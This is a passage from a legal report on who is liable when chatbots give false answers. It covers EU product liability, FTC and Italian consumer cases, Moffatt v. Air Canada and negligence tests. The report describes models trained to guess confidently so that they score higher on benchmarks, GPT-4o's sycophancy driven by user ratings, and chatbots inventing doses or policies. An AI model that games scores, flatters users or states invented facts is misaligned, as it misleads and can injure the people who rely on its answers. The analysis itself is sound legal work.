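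A developer will argue that a chatbot is likewise only a medium and that the false dose is information. The injured user can reply that the software's function is to compose answers, so a tendency to invent doses is a characteristic of the software itself. The user's argument is more convincing because a chatbot produces its answer by running, whereas an e-book's text exists before anyone opens the file. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm it causes. No court has been able to decide the question, because the directive does not yet apply.

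The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed the date. Older products remain under the old rules, but a chatbot that has been available for years could still come under the new ones if it is substantially modified. The recitals treat such a product as new from the time of the modification, even if the change came from a software update or the system's own continuous learning. Replacing the underlying model might qualify if it created a new hazard or increased the risk in a way that the developer had not foreseen in its original risk assessment. A small update probably would not.

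The directive also depends on national legislation, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their legislation. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. In Germany, Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that parliament had passed the law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, wrote that Germany's new rules for apps and AI systems were due on 9 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported that the Austrian government had still not sent parliament a bill on 4 December.

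A directive does not bind private companies until a country writes it into national law. An injured Austrian may therefore have to rely on the older Austrian rules for now, although courts must interpret them in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Proving a defect in Europe

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test does not use the three American categories. The court considers, among other things, the product's design and presentation, its foreseeable uses, its intended users and its ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as by an inattentive user, so a developer could not easily argue that nobody should ask a chatbot about medicines.

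A claimant does not formally need to prove an alternative design, but evidence of one would help show what safety people can expect. Pointing to a newer model that hallucinates less is not enough, because under the directive a better product does not by itself make an older one defective. The directive is stricter about products whose whole purpose is to prevent harm. If an app sold to catch dangerous combinations of medicines misses one, the court must take that failure into account.

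Disclaimers carry much less weight than they did in *Walters*. According to the European Union's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot avoid liability simply by listing every possible side effect. The company also cannot exclude its liability in the terms of service, though it may pay less if the user was also at fault. A user who ignored a 4-gram limit printed on the packet could lose some or all of the €25,000.

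Proof is usually the hardest part of a case about software, and the directive helps claimants considerably with it. Once the injured user has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to compile new documents from its existing data. The user might ask for every test of the chatbot's answers about doses, and for complaints about similar errors.

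Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence or has broken a mandatory safety rule against this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A chatbot answer that recommends twice the safe dose of a drug might qualify, since nobody would defend it as correct. The developer would argue that everyone knows chatbots make some mistakes, so a single error is not an obvious malfunction.

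Another presumption, which may matter more for AI, applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the injury. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity and say that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. For the false dose, an expert's test of 1,000 questions would probably be enough to show that a defect is likely, and the developer would then have to rebut the presumption.

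The American actual malice standard can discourage a developer from measuring its chatbot's errors, but ignorance offers little protection under the directive. The developer's state of mind is irrelevant, and a developer without test results has no evidence to rebut the claimant's test.

The rules will vary somewhat between countries. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumption easier to obtain. Finland also plans not to fine companies that refuse to disclose evidence, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025). That may not matter much, because a company that refuses still faces the presumption of a defect.

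### What a developer could say in its defence

The defence that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect is almost certain to fail for ordinary hallucinations, because researchers and developers have published on them for years. It might succeed for a new kind of failure that no known test would have revealed. Freeman and colleagues list nine countries that plan to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft does not include it.

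Companies can normally also escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they placed the product on the market. This seldom works for a chatbot on the developer's own servers. Because the developer can change the software at any time, the chatbot counts as still under the developer's control under the directive, and the developer is responsible for faulty updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. The defence based on scientific knowledge can also depend on what was learned while the developer kept control. A developer that ignored a proven new method of preventing false doses would therefore have a weak defence, even if the method did not exist at launch.

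A pharmacy that puts its own brand on a chatbot running on someone else's model counts as the chatbot's manufacturer. The model's developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the fault lay in the pharmacy's design or instructions. If the pharmacy had told the model always to give a dose, the developer would have a strong defence. If the model invented doses whatever sensible instructions it was given, both companies would be liable.

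### Which losses count

Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death or personal injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. Claims have no minimum amount. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination unless they accompany one of these kinds of damage. Harm to reputation is not listed either. The table applies these limits to several misleading answers, assuming the claimant can prove a defect.

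| Misleading answer | Loss | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the safe dose of a painkiller | Liver damage, medical bills, lost wages | Yes |
| A computer command that erases a user's family photographs | Cost of recovering them | Yes, unless the user can restore them free of charge |
| The same command, given to a shop owner | Lost business records | No |
| False tax advice | Penalties | No |
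| An invented fraud conviction | The roofing firm's cancelled contract | No |
| An invented conviction of a private individual | Damaged reputation, followed by certified depression | Possibly for the illness, but not for the reputation |

The last row is untested. The directive counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury, and it protects anyone a defective product injures, not only its user. Someone who became ill after a false accusation could therefore try to claim, but the court would have to accept that a false accusation is a failure of safety and that it caused the illness.

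The injured user and the taxpayer both lost €25,000 because the same model guessed. The user's medical bills and lost wages count because they result from an injury, but the taxpayer's penalties don't, because they result from none of the listed types of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents that act on a customer's behalf: a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault when the agent injures people, but not when the agent loses their money.

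American product liability law also generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law and other torts. Torys suggests that someone who relied on a false statement from an AI system might claim for negligent misrepresentation. That person would have to prove that the developer or deployer was careless, which a physically injured user could avoid by suing in product liability.

European politicians disagree about whether to close the gap. In the October 2026 debate that Stanciuc covered, the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. The comparison is effective but does not illustrate this gap, because the revised directive already covers injuries from software. The directive leaves out victims like the taxpayer and the roofer. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook,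 but the act does not entitle victims to compensation.

The limits on compensation affect which errors a developer has a financial reason to fix. A developer that expects claims under the directive has good reason to check doses against official sources, which would protect every user who asks about a medicine, including those who would never sue. It could also refuse all questions about doses, but then users who would have received correct answers would get none. Neither measure would improve the chatbot's tax advice. Training the model to abstain when it is unsure could reduce errors on both subjects, but it would lower the compensation the developer owes under product liability law only by preventing injuries.

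## How does consumer protection law treat a chatbot that misleads its users?

Consumer protection law might help the taxpayer who lost €25,000 by following a chatbot's false advice. Product liability law excludes that loss because it is purely financial, but most consumer cases are about wasted money. However, consumer law mainly governs what businesses say to sell things, and an answer to a tax question is not clearly a sales pitch.

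In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. The FTC (2016) restated its test for deception in a policy on disguised advertising. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, meaning it would probably affect their conduct or decisions about a product. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was actually misled, so a careful company that makes a false claim in good faith still breaks the law.

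Suppose a developer advertises that its assistant gives accurate tax answers, and the assistant then tells a subscriber that a new kitchen is tax-deductible. The answer is false, and it is good evidence that the advertisement is false too. The developer can correct the advertisement by editing a web page, but to correct the answer it has to change the assistant's behavior. American authorities have so far pursued AI companies almost entirely over their advertising.

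### Claims about accuracy

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical notes and summaries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement with the company.

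If Pieces meant one severe error per 100,000 summaries, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. (At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none in n summaries is 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000.) If Pieces meant errors per sentence, or errors left after a doctor had corrected the draft, the same figure would describe a much less reliable product.

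The five-year settlement addresses this ambiguity. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces could comply with these marketing terms without preventing any hallucinations. Healthcare Dive reports that the company denied wrongdoing and stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement. Pieces told The HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate and was the agreement's only focus.

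The FTC brought a similar case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the chatbot's work. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) finalised an order that required the company to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The *Decision and Order* also bars the company from making claims about how well the service performs unless it has competent and reliable evidence for them.

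The violation in that case was the advertising. In a letter to commenters on the draft order, the FTC described the core deceptive conduct as overstating what the service could do. The bad answers mattered as evidence of harm. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, wrote that subscribers had probably relied on inadequate contracts and ineffective legal filings.

The lack of testing mattered because, under American law, an objective advertising claim implies that the company has a reasonable basis for it. A company that claims, without having checked, that its chatbot matches a lawyer can therefore be liable even if the claim later turns out to be true. This adds a process requirement to an outcome-based test, but only for companies that make objective claims about their products.

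This gives companies an incentive to say only that a product "may make mistakes", which doesn't help customers, because publishing a precise hallucination rate is useful but risky. However, if customers choose products by error rate, developers have a reason to make a structural fix, since they must achieve a low rate before they can advertise one. The hospitals that bought from Pieces presumably cared about accuracy, but people using a free chatbot may never look at an error rate.

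The FTC has continued to bring cases about advertising. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service based on "active listening". These cases show what the agency will allege and what companies will agree to, but little about how a judge would rule. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) observed in March that none of the FTC's consumer protection cases on AI appeared to have reached a decision on the merits.

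### The FTC's position on false answers

One earlier FTC case came closer to judging what a model wrote. In 2024 the agency alleged that Rytr, an AI writing service, generated customer reviews full of invented details that would deceive readers. The FTC reopened the case in December 2025 and set aside its order, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The agency now cites the reversal as evidence that it is careful not to burden AI innovation.

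On 1 July 2026 the FTC released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It mainly targets companies that secretly steer a model towards aims its users would not expect, especially ideological ones, while marketing the model as accurate. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that hallucinations caused by technological limitations would not in themselves raise concerns under Section 5, though misleading people about how often they occur might. Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

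Under this proposal, the FTC would probably not take up the taxpayer's case, because the developer did not steer the model towards bad tax advice. The proposal would also make federal policy depend on how and why a company designed its model, even though the deception test requires no proof of intent. A company could commit a violation by suppressing a true answer for undisclosed reasons, yet would not commit one if its model gave a false answer unintentionally.

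But "technological limitations" is a doubtful description of many hallucinations because, as Kalai and colleagues showed, developers train and score models in ways that reward guessing. A developer that knowingly trains its model to guess so that it ranks higher on leaderboards has arguably put an undisclosed objective ahead of accuracy. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings raises the same problem. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the theory as covering ideological "or other" objectives, so a claimant could make this argument. However, the FTC's own examples are about ideology and political pressure, and it has given no sign that it wants to extend the theory to benchmark scores.

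The proposal could even affect output patches. According to Inside Privacy, the agency's concerns include changing answers in response to public pressure or to avoid liability under certain state laws. A developer that quietly blocked true reports about a dishonest roofer to avoid a lawsuit might therefore have to disclose the block.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object to the whole approach in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their digital rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wants the FTC to return to ordinary consumer protection. The objection has some force, because an agency that decides which departures from accuracy are ideological must also decide which facts are accurate. It has much less force against a rule on invented convictions or wrong tax rates, because these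 can be checked against official records.

### State laws and state lawsuits

The proposal also targets state legislation. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The agency's main example is Colorado's revised AI Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC argues that fear of liability for discriminatory results could lead developers to distort accurate answers, and that a state cannot require a company to deceive people.

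No court has tested this theory. The International Center for Law & Economics told the agency that the FTC Act is a poor fit for the established forms of implied pre-emption, in which federal law displaces conflicting state law without an express provision. Even if the theory succeeded, it might not protect a developer from a state claim over false answers, because a state law against inventing criminal convictions, for example, does not require anyone to alter a truthful output.

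State attorneys general can bring their own cases, as Texas did against Pieces and Florida has done against OpenAI. State courts may view hallucinations differently from the FTC, but many states tell their courts to follow the agency's interpretations to some degree, and Florida's consumer protection statute requires courts to give them "great weight". If the FTC adopts its proposal, developers will quote it there. The agency's interests may also be widening, since it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

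### A chatbot that speaks for a seller

A business has a much weaker defense when its chatbot misstates the business's own terms. The clearest example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, mentioned earlier, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after the trip. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow this.

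Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the airline's website more than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

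The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. In practice, the tribunal spent very little time on whether the airline had been careful. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used or how anyone had checked its answers, and the tribunal concluded that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company with good testing records might have done better, although it would still have had to explain why its chatbot contradicted its own policy page.

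The Air Canada decision does not bind other courts and involved a small sum, but it shows how much easier a claim becomes when the chatbot's owner also sets the policies it describes. Air Canada could have checked every answer about fares against its own policy, whereas the developer of a general chatbot has no equivalent document covering all of tax law. Air Canada could also have fixed the error easily, by correcting one answer or withdrawing the chatbot, without changing any underlying model. How much of such a loss the model's developer should bear is a separate question.

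### Care as a defence in EU law

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a general ban on practices that are contrary to "professional diligence" and likely to distort the average consumer's economic behaviour significantly. Professional diligence means the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a business in its field, measured by honest market practice and good faith. Professional diligence is a process standard, much like negligence. If it were the only test, a developer could defend itself by describing how it selects its training data and evaluates its models.

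But the directive also defines misleading practices separately and treats them as unfair. The Court of Justice had to decide how the two provisions fit together in *CHS Tour Services* (C-435/11, 2013). The case was a dispute between two Austrian travel agencies that sold ski holidays. One agency's brochure advertised certain hotels as available only through it. This was false, although the agency had been diligent. It had asked the hotels about other bookings and obtained contractual promises of exclusivity, and it did not know that the hotels had broken them by also letting rooms to its rival.

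The court held that if a statement meets the directive's definition of a misleading practice, no one needs to show that the business also fell short of professional diligence. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, reached a similar result through different reasoning in 2013. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), the form in which the Chinese AI company offered commitments to the Italian authorities, quotes the Council's view that a practice likely to mislead the average consumer thereby breaches the duty of diligence.

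The Court of Justice went further in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable company had given a single customer the wrong end date for a billing period, which led to a small extra charge. The court held that wrong information given to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company did not intend to mislead and the customer could have found the correct information elsewhere. A European airline whose chatbot made the same mistake as Air Canada's would therefore have little defence.

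The directive is harder to apply to general chatbots. It covers practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and its list of misleading information concerns matters such as the product's characteristics, its price and the customer's rights. An airline's chatbot gives this kind of information when it describes refunds, but a general chatbot's tax advice is the product itself rather than a statement by the developer about the product. An authority will therefore find it easier to complain that the developer failed to tell users how unreliable the answers are than to complain about a wrong answer itself.

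### The DeepSeek case

In April 2025, Italy's competition authority, AGCM, opened a case against DeepSeek for telling users too little about hallucinations. DeepSeek's website carried the notice "Generated by AI, for reference only", but it was in English even when people wrote in Italian.

Italian consumer protection law applied to DeepSeek even though its service was free and it ran no advertising campaigns in Italy. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* explains that AGCM treats the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when nobody pays. Under this approach, a developer that has promised nothing can still mislead users by leaving out a warning.

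DeepSeek offered a process-based defence, arguing that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations and that it met its duty of diligence by improving its training data and letting its models consult outside sources. Under the reasoning in *CHS Tour Services*, this defence should not excuse misleading information, although that ruling concerned a false statement rather than an omission. AGCM did not have to decide the point because it accepted commitments from the company.

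Italy's communications regulator disputed AGCM's authority to act, arguing that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and fell under the Digital Services Act. AGCM's officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a Dalida song with nearly that title, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCM concluded that a chatbot is not simply a search engine, a view closer to the Munich court's view of AI text than to the Berlin court's.

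AGCM (2025) closed the case on 16 December 2025 without finding an infringement and made DeepSeek's commitments binding. DeepSeek had to add a permanent notice in Italian below the chat box, telling users to always check answers because they may contain inaccuracies. It had to show similar notices on the registration page and after answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also had to translate its terms of use and run workshops on Italian consumer law for its staff.

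DeepSeek also promised to filter poor data out of the model's training text, train the model on specially written questions and answers, penalise hallucinations during reinforcement learning, and prioritise authoritative sources when the model searches the web. These are the right kinds of measures, and penalising false answers in training could fix the underlying problem if the company's reward model can detect them.

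There are two reasons to doubt that the commitments changed the model much. DeepSeek described most of the technical work in the past tense, as something it had already built or optimised. The decision also set no target for reducing hallucinations and did not require published tests from before and after the changes. AGCM wrote that the notices alone answered its objection, and it welcomed the technical work as an addition.

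The follow-up supports the same conclusion. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), published on 30 April, announced that DeepSeek, the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI had added permanent warnings. It gives no error rate for any model. Only DeepSeek had promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, and it is unknown whether its answers improved along with its notices.

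### When is a warning enough?

A user who reads a false answer about a roofer may mistakenly believe that the chatbot is reliable and that the roofer has a fraud conviction. A notice that answers may be wrong can correct only the belief that the chatbot is reliable.

If the deception lies in how the company presented its product, a good notice cures it, because the user then knows what kind of product it is and can decide whether to rely on it. The FTC's proposal sets a fairly demanding standard for such notices. They must be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, and a line in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing still suggests that the product gives the best possible answer. AGCM's objections to DeepSeek's old notice reflect the same idea. The notice was in a foreign language and did not clearly tell users to check anything.

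Warnings seem to change behaviour much less than they change legal liability. The FTC's proposal cites a finding that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking, which PPC Land traces to a Forbes column about research by Anthropic. If that is roughly right, at most about 100 of every 1,000 people who receive a false answer will check it, and not all of them will discover the error. The figure is second-hand, and the rate probably varies a great deal by subject, since people may well check a drug dose more often than a film's release date.

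A developer can add a banner in an afternoon, at no cost per answer and without lowering a benchmark score. The agreement check that reduced GPT-5's errors makes every answer more expensive. If the banner satisfies the authority, the developer has no legal reason to pay for the check.

A more specific warning, such as "I found no court record of this conviction," would be more useful because the homeowner would know exactly what to doubt. But the chatbot can honestly give that warning only if the developer has built it to look for the record, which is most of the work of a structural fix. Authorities could encourage developers to do this by refusing to accept the same notice on every answer.

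### Orders and compliance programmes

An authority that objects to a misleading statement often ends up supervising a company's procedures. The table compares the four main cases.

| Case | What went wrong | What the company had to do | Could it comply without changing the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces (Texas) | Hallucination rate that the state thought inaccurate | Explain its metrics or have an auditor substantiate them | Yes |
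| DoNotPay (FTC) | Untested claim to match a human lawyer | Pay $193,000, notify subscribers, hold evidence for future claims | Yes, by dropping the claims |
| DeepSeek (Italy) | Too little warning about hallucinations | Add notices, train staff, work on the model, report to the authority | No, but it had no target to meet |
| Air Canada (British Columbia) | False answer about refunds | Pay about C$812 | Yes |

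The FTC relies on such orders partly because it has few other tools. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of going directly to federal court to get refunds for consumers. FTC orders usually last 20 years and require the company to keep records and report on its compliance. Each breach of an order can carry a penalty of more than $50,000. The agency has to prove deception only once, and the company's duties after that are largely about process.

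European authorities can usually fine companies for the original infringement, and since 2022 EU countries have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation. Italy's decision on DeepSeek provides for fines of between €10,000 and €10 million if the company breaks its commitments, and a suspension of business for up to 30 days if it does so repeatedly. DeepSeek could be fined for leaving out a banner it promised to display, but it is hard to see how AGCM could penalize it because its model still hallucinates, since DeepSeek never promised a particular hallucination rate.

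An authority could close that gap without a new law by writing a measurement into the commitments. For example, AGCM could have had an independent tester put the same 1,000 Italian questions to DeepSeek's chatbot before the changes and six months later, keeping the questions secret so that DeepSeek could not train on them. DeepSeek would have had to publish both error rates, and adding a banner would not have lowered the second one.

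## What would a court examine if it judged the development process?

DeepSeek told the Italian competition authority that it had been diligent in reducing hallucinations, and the authority closed the case without deciding whether this was true. A court hearing a negligence claim would have to decide whether the developer had been diligent. Suppose the user who took twice the safe dose of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice sues the developer for negligence in an American court. The user must prove duty, breach, injury and causation.

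### Duty and injury

Liver damage satisfies the injury requirement, and duty should also be easy to establish. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2024) explains that defendants seldom contest duty because courts now define it very broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others.

Duty is the main obstacle for the taxpayer and the roofing firm, because their losses are purely financial. Courts often dismiss such claims because they fear unlimited liability and think contracts allocate the risk better. According to Choi, a minority of courts allow these claims if the loss is limited to an identifiable group, and the restriction on purely financial claims does not apply to professional malpractice. A taxpayer can therefore sue a careless accountant, but the malpractice exception may not cover a chatbot, because it has no professional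 licence.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem". If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against the developer and cannot sue the agent. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover AI behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or that violates clear safety expectations. The roofing firm could argue that everyone expects a chatbot not to invent criminal convictions. But courts would have to adopt this proposal, and the constitutional limits on defamation claims would probably still apply.

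### Weighing a precaution against the harm it prevents

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

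B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution reduces a risk without eliminating it, the right-hand side becomes the expected loss that the precaution would avoid.

Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions about doses a year. In the earlier example, a source check cut wrong doses from 40 per 1,000 answers to 8, so it would prevent 32,000 wrong answers a year. If one wrong answer in 10,000 causes an injury costing $25,000, the check prevents 3.2 injuries a year, worth $80,000. At 2 cents an answer, the check costs $20,000. It also withholds 30,000 correct answers, and if each of those users spends a dollar's worth of time finding the leaflet, that adds $30,000. Leaving out the check would be negligent because the total burden of $50,000 is less than the $80,000 in injuries it prevents.

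A second check that prevented another 2,000 wrong answers would avoid only $5,000 in injuries. If it also cost $20,000, a reasonable developer could leave it out and would owe nothing in negligence to anyone injured by the remaining errors.

The comparison includes the expected losses of everyone the precaution would protect, not just the claimant's. This favours structural fixes, because training the model to abstain could prevent injuries from thousands of medicines, rather than just the one that a filter would cover.

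The result depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If only one wrong answer in 20,000 caused an injury, the source check would prevent $40,000 of harm and the developer would win. Juries seldom do such a calculation anyway. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

### When a whole industry is careless

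Developers will reply that they did what their competitors do. Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Their crews would have heard the storm warnings on working radio receivers, but most tug companies did not supply them. Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting useful equipment. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision as weighing the cost of a receiver against the cost of the lost cargo.

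Under this precedent, a developer cannot defend training its model to guess merely by showing that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The claimant would still have to identify a precaution equivalent to the radio. Asking the model twice and abstaining if the answers disagree is a good candidate, because it is simple and anyone who runs a chatbot can do it. The spread of hallucination rates among leading models in autumn 2026 would also help the claimant, since one developer's low rate is evidence of what others could achieve.

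Choi notes, however, that courts would not expect a reasonable developer to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. If one laboratory published a new training method, courts would probably not expect a developer to use it until others had done so successfully.

Choi also suggests a more lenient standard. Courts usually judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and accept a minority school of thought if it has an established practice. Choi thinks this may suit AI because methods change quickly and experts disagree. Experts would still have to explain the industry's customs in court, and obviously unacceptable practices would lead to liability. For hallucinations, however, a customary standard would give up the main advantage of *The T.J. Hooper*, because a developer could defend rewarding guessing by showing that other developers do the same.

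Written standards could give courts a firmer test to apply. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could already carry legal weight as evidence of reasonable practice. Choi is less optimistic about the NIST framework, which lists broad principles but leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement. A developer could follow it carefully without deciding what rate of false doses is too high.

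### Can judges assess training choices?

Choi defends negligence liability because it directs attention to the people who build AI. The EU's AI Act and product liability focus on technical features, such as the computing power used in training or an unsafe design. In Choi's view, that lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause.

Ramakrishnan's defence is more qualified and concerns the powerful general-purpose models behind chatbots. These models can cause harm in too many ways for a specialised rule to cover, including through internal use that involves no sale. They also benefit people who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit, so it may withhold useful answers. Under negligence, a court can count those wider benefits, such as a chatbot's accurate warning to homeowners about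 a dishonest roofer.

A court does not need to trace an answer through a model's internal calculations to judge how a company developed the model, just as it does not need neuroscience to decide whether a driver was careless. Ramakrishnan argues that in ordinary car cases, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, release decisions and accident rates. This is a reply to the common objection that courts lack the expertise to judge how a company trained a neural network. Ramakrishnan quotes Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, who feared that trials over automated vehicles would depend on "esoteric, alleged engineering failures".

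This reply works better for some choices than for others. A jury can understand a decision to release a medical chatbot without testing the doses it gives. It is much harder to judge whether a developer gave too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and even OpenAI did not isolate how much that reward contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. A claimant would usually do better to challenge the failure to test than the weight given to ratings.

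Finding an expert witness may be harder than explaining the evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent evaluators used to work at the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to models. He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", which would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behavior alone, without expert testimony. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had taken reasonable care.

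The doctrine seems to suit a case where a chatbot recommends twice the safe dose, but not one where it gives an arguable answer about a tax deduction. The false output would get the claimant to a jury, but the developer could still win by proving that it had developed the chatbot carefully. The doctrine would also make smaller claims more affordable to bring.

### Evidence from inside the company

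Where no such inference is available, the claimant needs records of what the developer knew and did.

| Evidence | What would help the claimant | What would help the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | High error rates on similar questions, or no test at all | Relevant tests, with a limit that the model met |
| Reward design | Full marks for lucky guesses, or raters told to prefer confident answers | Penalties for false answers and credit for abstaining |
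| Incident logs | Earlier errors of the same kind | Few incidents, with a cause recorded for each |
| Release decisions | Managers who overruled testers or shortened testing | A delayed launch, or a narrower one, after poor results |
| Response to complaints | A filter for one name and no further inquiry | A search for similar errors affecting other people |

Some of this evidence is already public. OpenAI has said that it released the GPT-4o update without a sycophancy test, despite some expert testers' doubts. That account would give an injured user a good start on proving breach.

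Other evidence has to come from lawsuits. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before a Google product. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed. Ramakrishnan cites these pleadings as a sign that claimants have reason to investigate a company's conduct even when they could base their claim on the output alone, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can lead to larger awards.

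Besides proving that the developer was careless, an injured user must prove that the carelessness caused the harm. If the developer never tested its chatbot on doses, the user must show that testing would have led the developer to change the chatbot or delay the launch, and that the user would then not have received the false answer. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that the opacity of AI models will make this difficult, and he prefers strict liability partly for that reason.

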